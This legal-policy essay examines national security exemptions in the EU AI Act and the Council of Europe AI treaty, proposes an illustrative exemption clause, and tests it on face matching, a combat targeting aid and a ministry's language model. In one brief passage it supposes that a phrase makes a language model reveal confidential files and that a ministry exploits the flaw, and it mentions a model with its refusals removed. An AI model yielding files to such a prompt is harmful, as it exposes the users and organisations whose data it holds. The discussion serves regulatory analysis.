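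An army can copy a commercial AI model to fifty bases in an afternoon, while the supplier keeps the original and sells it to hospitals. Deleting one copy does not show that the others have been deleted. An inspector could record a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's file, to confirm that the version in use is the one the army tested. But inspectors could not use it to work out how many copies exist, and it changes if the army retrains the model even slightly. Inspectors could also count the specialised chips on which large models run, but a count would not show whether the chips are running weather forecasts or targeting programs.

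A supplier might also retrain its commercial model on battlefield data and then sell the result to police forces. A rule modelled on paragraph 14 would not treat this as a return to civilian use, because the army would never have handed over its own copy.

The duties would therefore have to apply to particular versions and uses of software rather than to objects. Directive 3000.09 already requires a new review when a weapon's algorithm or intended targets change substantially, and the AI Act applies to an army's software when police use it against ordinary crime. A statute could combine these approaches by requiring the ministry to record each version and its permitted uses, and to hand over the test results before anyone else receives a copy. The supplier would also have to test any civilian model it had trained on military data.

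## A bounded exemption clause, tried on three cases

Legislators who want to limit security exemptions without abolishing them need a clause that specifies when an agency may depart from a duty, for how long, and who oversees it. Campaigners and parliamentarians have proposed parts of such a clause for the AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty, but governments accepted none of the main proposals.

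### The amendments that failed

In 2022, ECNL proposed a narrower text for Article 2(3) of the AI Act. In its explanation, ECNL demanded that any national security exemption be strictly necessary and proportionate, but it left this test out of the draft article. The draft said only that such exemptions would be "without prejudice" to EU law wherever EU law applied, so a judge would have had to find the test elsewhere, for example in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The draft also did not specify who would decide on an exemption or when it would end.

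The Conference of INGOs, which represents civil society at the Council of Europe, took a similar position on the AI treaty in 2023. Its *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* gave the negotiators two options. They could leave national security out of the text, so that national courts would weigh it under existing human rights treaties, or they could mention it only as a ground for restricting rights, provided the restriction had a clear basis in law and was necessary and proportionate.

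CINGO's best argument concerned countries outside Europe. Mexico, the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel all took part in the negotiations, but the European Convention on Human Rights does not bind them, so defenders of the exclusion cannot point to it as a limit on those countries' security agencies. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights does bind them, but no court enforces it.

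The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, whose members come from national parliaments, proposed the most detailed amendments in its April 2024 opinion, *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence*. The amendments would have let a state restrict the treaty if its AI activities were "necessary to protect its national security or national defence interests", complied with international law and respected democratic institutions. The Assembly also wanted to delete the unconditional exclusion for defence and give national oversight bodies the power to investigate and act on complaints.

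In *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Ævarsdóttir (2024), the Icelandic parliamentarian who prepared the opinion, explained these changes. She objected that a state must report on how it treats private companies under the treaty but not on what it excludes for national security. She also objected that a drafting group open only to potential parties had settled the treaty's scope at the last moment, leaving everyone else no time for a meaningful debate.

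The Assembly's necessity test was flawed because it applied to the AI activity and not to the departure from the treaty. An army that needed a program could have skipped assessing the program's risks without showing that the assessment would interfere with it. Ævarsdóttir suggested that the treaty's explanatory report could set out the usual tests of legality, necessity and proportionality, which might have fixed this. The amendment also had no expiry date.

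In *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*, the campaign group CAIDP called on governments to accept the Assembly's recommendations. The governments adopted the treaty in May 2024 with both exclusions, worded almost as they were in the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), which the governments had sent to the Assembly in March. Ævarsdóttir had already thought it unrealistic to reopen the compromise on private companies, and the compromise on security was probably just as hard to reopen.

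### An illustrative clause

The clause below would replace Article 2(3) of the AI Act. It only illustrates how the different limits might work together, and nobody has proposed it in this form. Its parts come from derogation notices, American pollution law, the rulings on secret surveillance and the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons.

1. An armed force or intelligence service may depart from a duty in this Act for a specific activity that defends the country or protects national security. The Act applies in full to its other activities.
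2. The responsible minister must first sign a certificate that names the system, its version and the activity, and gives a reason for lifting each duty. In an emergency, a senior officer may sign instead.
3. A certificate may lift a duty only as far as performing it would defeat the activity or give an enemy useful information. It releases the supplier to the same extent.
4. A certificate expires after a year, or earlier if the activity ends or the system changes substantially. The minister may renew it only on new evidence that the agency still cannot perform the duty.
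5. The agency must notify a security-cleared reviewer, independent of the government, before it uses any system whose failure could kill someone or seriously harm their rights. It must enclose any certificate, and give notice again if the system changes substantially. If lives depend on immediate use, it may give notice up to 72 hours later.
6. No certificate may lift the following core duties for these systems. The agency must test each version before use as fully as time permits, and complete the tests within 30 days. It must record what the system does, set limits on its use, and withdraw it if it does not stay within them. No agency may let AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, or use AI to covertly manipulate its own country's voters.
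7. The reviewer may read every relevant file, repeat the tests and order the agency to stop using a system that breaks these rules. The agency may appeal to a court that can hear secret evidence. During active combat, the minister may postpone an order for up to 14 days.

The deadlines are guesses, and legislators would have to settle them with people who run such systems. The clause also assumes that national security can be defined. The EU court's definition, which covers threats to a country's basic structures, would work in most cases.

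### A face-matching system for police and an intelligence service

Suppose a company sells the same live facial recognition software to a police force and an intelligence service. The service uses it in a railway station to look for foreign agents. The clause would change a good deal for the service, but nothing for the police, who must already follow Article 5, or for the company, which must meet the Act's high-risk duties from December 2027 because it also sells to police.

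| | AI Act now | Illustrative clause |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on the service | None | The core duties, and any others that its certificate does not lift |
| Who learns of the use | Nobody, under the Act | The cleared reviewer |
| What someone outside the service can review | Whether the use is exclusively for national security, if they find out about it | The certificate, the error rates and the logs |
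| What the service loses | Nothing | Time for a trial in the station, and some secrecy |

The service would have a good case for lifting part of the ban on live facial recognition. The crimes for which police may use it include terrorism and sabotage but not espionage, so without a certificate the service could not use it to search for most spies. The service could also justify not notifying the two ordinary regulators, whose staff may lack security clearance. But it would struggle to justify doing without a judge's approval, since judges in several countries already approve secret surveillance.

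The service would still have to measure how often the software is wrong. In the earlier station example, 50 of the 54 people it flagged in a day were wrongly flagged. An officer who knew that would check a photograph carefully before following anyone. The trial would probably be short, because the supplier would already have tested the product for its police customers.

Governments would object that Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to them. An EU text reproduced by EU Monitor makes the same point about the Council of Europe's treaty. Given the EU court's rulings, this objection defeats at most part of the clause.

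It is stronger against some paragraphs than others, partly because of the Act's legal basis. The original Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national rules for the single market, and the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) relies on it too. That power easily covers a testing duty on a software company, but it is a poor basis for requiring an intelligence service to admit an inspector, especially if the service wrote the software itself and never sold it. ECNL replies that the EU shares responsibility for security within its territory, and cites two programmes in which national leaders promised to consider the security of the whole Union. But those political programmes gave the EU no authority over intelligence services.

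The safest answer to the legal objection is to split the clause, so that EU law binds the suppliers and each national parliament passes the paragraphs on agencies and their reviewer. But protection would then depend on the country, and the governments least willing to supervise their agencies would be the least likely to pass those paragraphs.

The service would also worry about leaks, but its certificate need not name any suspect, and the list of faces and the logs could stay on its premises. Governments have already accepted a similar arrangement for police. Henning's *The Member States' Wish List* published the text the Council proposed in the final AI Act negotiations in December 2023. That text would have required police to notify a regulator of every live use, without sensitive operational data, and given them 48 hours to seek approval in urgent cases, twice as long as the final Act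 allows.

However, an intelligence service has more to hide than a police force, and even a review by people with security clearance means that a few more people could leak which product the service uses. The clause cannot remove that risk, and legislators would have to decide whether undetected mistakes are worse than a possible leak.

In return, the clause would make it harder to use the system against other people. ECNL's *EU AI Act needs clear safeguards for AI systems* (2022) warns of surveillance tools that authorities acquired to detect terrorism and then used to monitor street protests or compliance with pandemic rules. If the service scanned a climate march for troublemakers, the AI Act would in principle already apply, but no regulator would know about the scan. Under the clause, the logs would show a scan at a date and place that the certificate did not cover, unless the service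 left it out.

### A targeting aid in active combat

In the next case, an army at war uses a program that analyses drone video and marks vehicles it classifies as enemy armour. An officer decides whether to fire. The supplier sells only to armed forces.

| | AI Act now | Illustrative clause |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on the army | None; the law of armed conflict applies | The core duties; the law of armed conflict applies |
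| Who learns of the use | Nobody, under the Act | The cleared reviewer, up to 72 hours later if lives depend on immediate use |
| What someone outside the army can review | Nothing under the Act; a court may examine a strike afterwards | Test results and logs |
| What the army loses | Nothing | Minutes or hours before each urgent update, and staff time |

Deleting Article 2(3) would achieve little here. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes policing, border control and hiring, but not combat, so most of its duties would still not apply to the program. For the same reason, the army would have few duties to seek exemption from and might not need a certificate. Nearly all the protection would come from the core duties and the notice to the reviewer.

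The army would object mainly to the delay. Suppose the enemy starts hiding its armoured vehicles under the tarpaulins that local lorries use, and the supplier retrains the program overnight. Analysts have already identified 400 vehicles in last week's video, half of them civilian. It takes two hours to run the new version on that video and check the results. The new version mistakes 30 of the 200 civilian vehicles for armour (15 per cent), up from 6 (3 per cent) with the old one.

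The commander might still prefer the new version if it finds far more hidden armour, but could tell officers to confirm every target with a second camera. Without the test, the army would discover the problem only after hitting civilian lorries.

Two hours is too long if the armour is already approaching. The clause therefore requires only as much testing as time permits, which might mean ten minutes with a few dozen images. This largely answers the objection about delay, but a commander can always abuse it by claiming there was no time. The reviewer could question that claim later, for example if a unit on a quiet front had skipped its tests for weeks.

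The right to postpone a stop order is a bigger concession. If the reviewer found that the program often mistook ambulances for armoured vehicles, the minister could keep it in use for another fortnight. The law of armed conflict would still bind the commanders, who could not later plead ignorance of the fault. This is poor protection for anyone in an ambulance during that fortnight, but few governments at war would accept a clause that let a reviewer switch off a weapon in the middle of a battle.

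A defence ministry could also point out that its enemy does none of this testing. *Chaos and Rules* (Gross, 2003) describes a more general version of this argument, in which some political realists say that a democracy should ignore the rules when fighting terrorists because terrorists ignore them. This is a bad reason to ignore civilians' safety, since an army must spare civilians even if its enemy does not. It is also a weaker reason to skip testing than it sounds, because a program that marks the wrong vehicles wastes ammunition and may direct fire at the army's own troops.

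Still, an enemy that deploys every update two hours sooner will sometimes gain an advantage, and the clause does not remove it. States may abandon limits that seem likely to lose them battles, as some European states showed when they decided in 2025 to leave the mine ban. The core duties are modest partly for this reason.

### A general-purpose model on a classified network

The clause works least well for a general-purpose model. Suppose a defence ministry installs a version of a commercial language model that no longer refuses questions about weapons. Thousands of employees use it to summarise intelligence, write code and plan supply routes, and the personnel office uses it to rank job applicants.

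| | AI Act now | Illustrative clause |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on the developer | Full model duties for the public version; disputed for the ministry's version | The same for the public version; for the ministry's version, any model duties that a certificate does not lift |
| Duties on the ministry | Only for ordinary uses, such as ranking applicants | The same, plus the core duties for dangerous uses |
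| Who learns of the ministry's version | Possibly the European Commission | The cleared reviewer, and the Commission unless a certificate prevents it |
| What someone outside the ministry can review | Tests of the public version | Tests of both versions, and a sample of requests and answers |
| What the ministry loses | Little | Time to test new versions, some secrecy and perhaps some suppliers |

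Unlike a face-matching program, a language model can do many different tasks. The ministry would have to write thousands of certificates if each task needed its own, but a single certificate for "intelligence analysis" would cover almost as much as the present exclusion. A workable compromise might be one certificate for the whole model, for example to keep its security incidents from ordinary regulators, and separate ones for dangerous uses such as choosing whom to investigate.

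Even then, an analyst could turn a harmless use into a dangerous one with a single prompt. Suppose the analyst asks the model which journalists are most likely to have sources inside the ministry. Because the ministry has not bought or changed anything, the request would not trigger a new certificate or notice. It would appear only in the logs, and the reviewer would find it only if it was in the sample they read. The clause makes such misuse riskier for the analyst but does not reliably prevent it.

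The logs would be highly sensitive because analysts' questions reveal what the ministry knows and what worries it. The reviewer would have to read them on the classified network. That network already holds the secret documents the model summarises, so the logs need not give spies a new place to attack, but they would make a successful attack more damaging.

The ministry would also have to repeat the tests, because developers release new versions often. It could run a standard set of questions overnight, but people would have to judge whether a supply plan was any good. If the ministry cannot wait, the clause lets it start using a version after a shorter test and finish testing within 30 days. A ministry with too few specialists might instead keep using an older model while a rival adopted a better one.

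The developer might cause delays too. An American company could refuse to show its test results to a European reviewer, or charge more for doing so. If only two or three companies made models good enough for the work, the ministry might have to choose between the best model and one it could lawfully use. A purchase contract that guaranteed the reviewer access to the test results would reduce this risk.

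The clause does not require the ministry to tell the developer about flaws it finds in the model. Suppose the ministry's tests show that a certain phrase makes the model reveal confidential files. The public version, which hospitals and banks use, probably has the same flaw. The ministry might prefer to keep quiet and exploit it against foreign users. The reviewer could order the ministry to stop using the model, but not to warn the developer. Legislators would need a separate rule on disclosure, perhaps modelled on the US government's procedure for deciding whether to reveal flaws its agencies find in ordinary software.

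### Whether limits make exemptions respectable

Some critics would reject the clause for the opposite reason, fearing that a signed certificate and an official reviewer would make departures from safety law look normal. Gross, a law professor, gives the best historical evidence for this fear.

In 1988 the British government restricted the right to silence in Northern Ireland. It justified the change by pointing to terrorists who refused to answer questions, but the new rules covered every criminal suspect there. Six years later Parliament adopted almost identical rules for England and Wales. Many people who opposed these rules had not objected to the earlier ones in Northern Ireland.

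Israel kept nearly all of the emergency regulations that Britain had imposed on Palestine in 1945. Menachem Begin, then leader of the opposition, called them "Nazi" and "tyrannical" in 1951. His own government later maintained that the country could not give up special security measures, though it reformed the detention rules. Israeli governments also had a separate power to issue emergency regulations. They first used it mainly for security, but after 1973 they routinely used it to handle labour disputes.

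Gross concludes that officials grow used to the convenience of such powers, and that each new crisis starts from the measures taken in the last one. Under the clause, a minister might similarly read the first certificates closely but later sign them without reading them. Police forces might then ask for certificates too. The clause allows them only for armed forces and intelligence services, but that boundary is hard to draw in a country such as Denmark, where the domestic intelligence service is part of the police.

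Gross would instead keep the most important rules absolute. An official who believed a catastrophe justified breaking one would break it, admit it openly and accept the risk of punishment. The public would then judge the official through elections, prosecutions or a law granting immunity. Gross argues that this "may preserve, rather than undermine, the rule of law", because the exception never enters the statute book and uncertainty about the verdict deters officials from breaking rules lightly.

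McCardle (2022), in *Extra-Positive Legal Measures*, objects that Gross's approach fails the people whom officials harm. Victims need a final ruling that they were wronged, and that ruling loses much of its value if the public can later approve what the court condemned. McCardle also thinks that Gross too readily treats an emergency as a matter of the greatest good for the greatest number, which can leave minorities to suffer the harm. In McCardle's alternative, officials could still depart from the written law in rare cases, but judges would decide whether those officials had respected fundamental constitutional principles.

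Gross's model suits secret AI systems particularly badly. It depends on an open confession, and an intelligence service cannot confess to using a system whose value lies in its secrecy. Gross also had rare disasters in mind, such as a bomb about to explode in a shopping centre, not an intelligence service running an untested program every working day.

The legal philosopher David Dyzenhaus answers Gross directly in *The compulsion of legality* (2009). He argues that governments must commit to acting through law even in an emergency. Otherwise, in his view, they will either exercise raw power that only looks legal or have no legal limits at all.

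Yet Dyzenhaus's *The Constitution of Law* also gives a good reason to distrust the clause. When Britain detained foreign terrorism suspects after 2001, a tribunal reviewed each case periodically, and the power to detain expired unless Parliament renewed it. The suspects still faced indefinite detention because the government regarded the threat as permanent. Dyzenhaus warns that a procedure with the form of law but no real protection is a "disguised" legal black hole, which lets a government claim legitimacy it has not earned.

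Foreign espionage is permanent too, so renewing an annual certificate could easily become a formality. The clause tries to prevent this by requiring a service to show that it still cannot comply with the duty, not just that the threat persists. For example, the service would have to show that seeking a judge's approval for its searches would still endanger them. This safeguard would work only if the reviewer were willing to refuse renewal.

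The British case also offers some encouragement. The detainees eventually won because the government had put its power in a statute and declared a derogation, which gave judges something to review. An intelligence service that relies on Article 2(3) gives judges much less to review. The clause also would not legalise anything the AI Act now forbids armies and intelligence services to do, since the Act does not apply to their security work. Normalisation would be a much more serious concern if legislators offered the same certificates to police, who now have stricter rules to follow.

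Gross's approach may still be right for the core duties, because no minister can waive them. A minister who thought the country's survival depended on breaking one would have to do so without a certificate, admit it, and answer to parliament and the courts.
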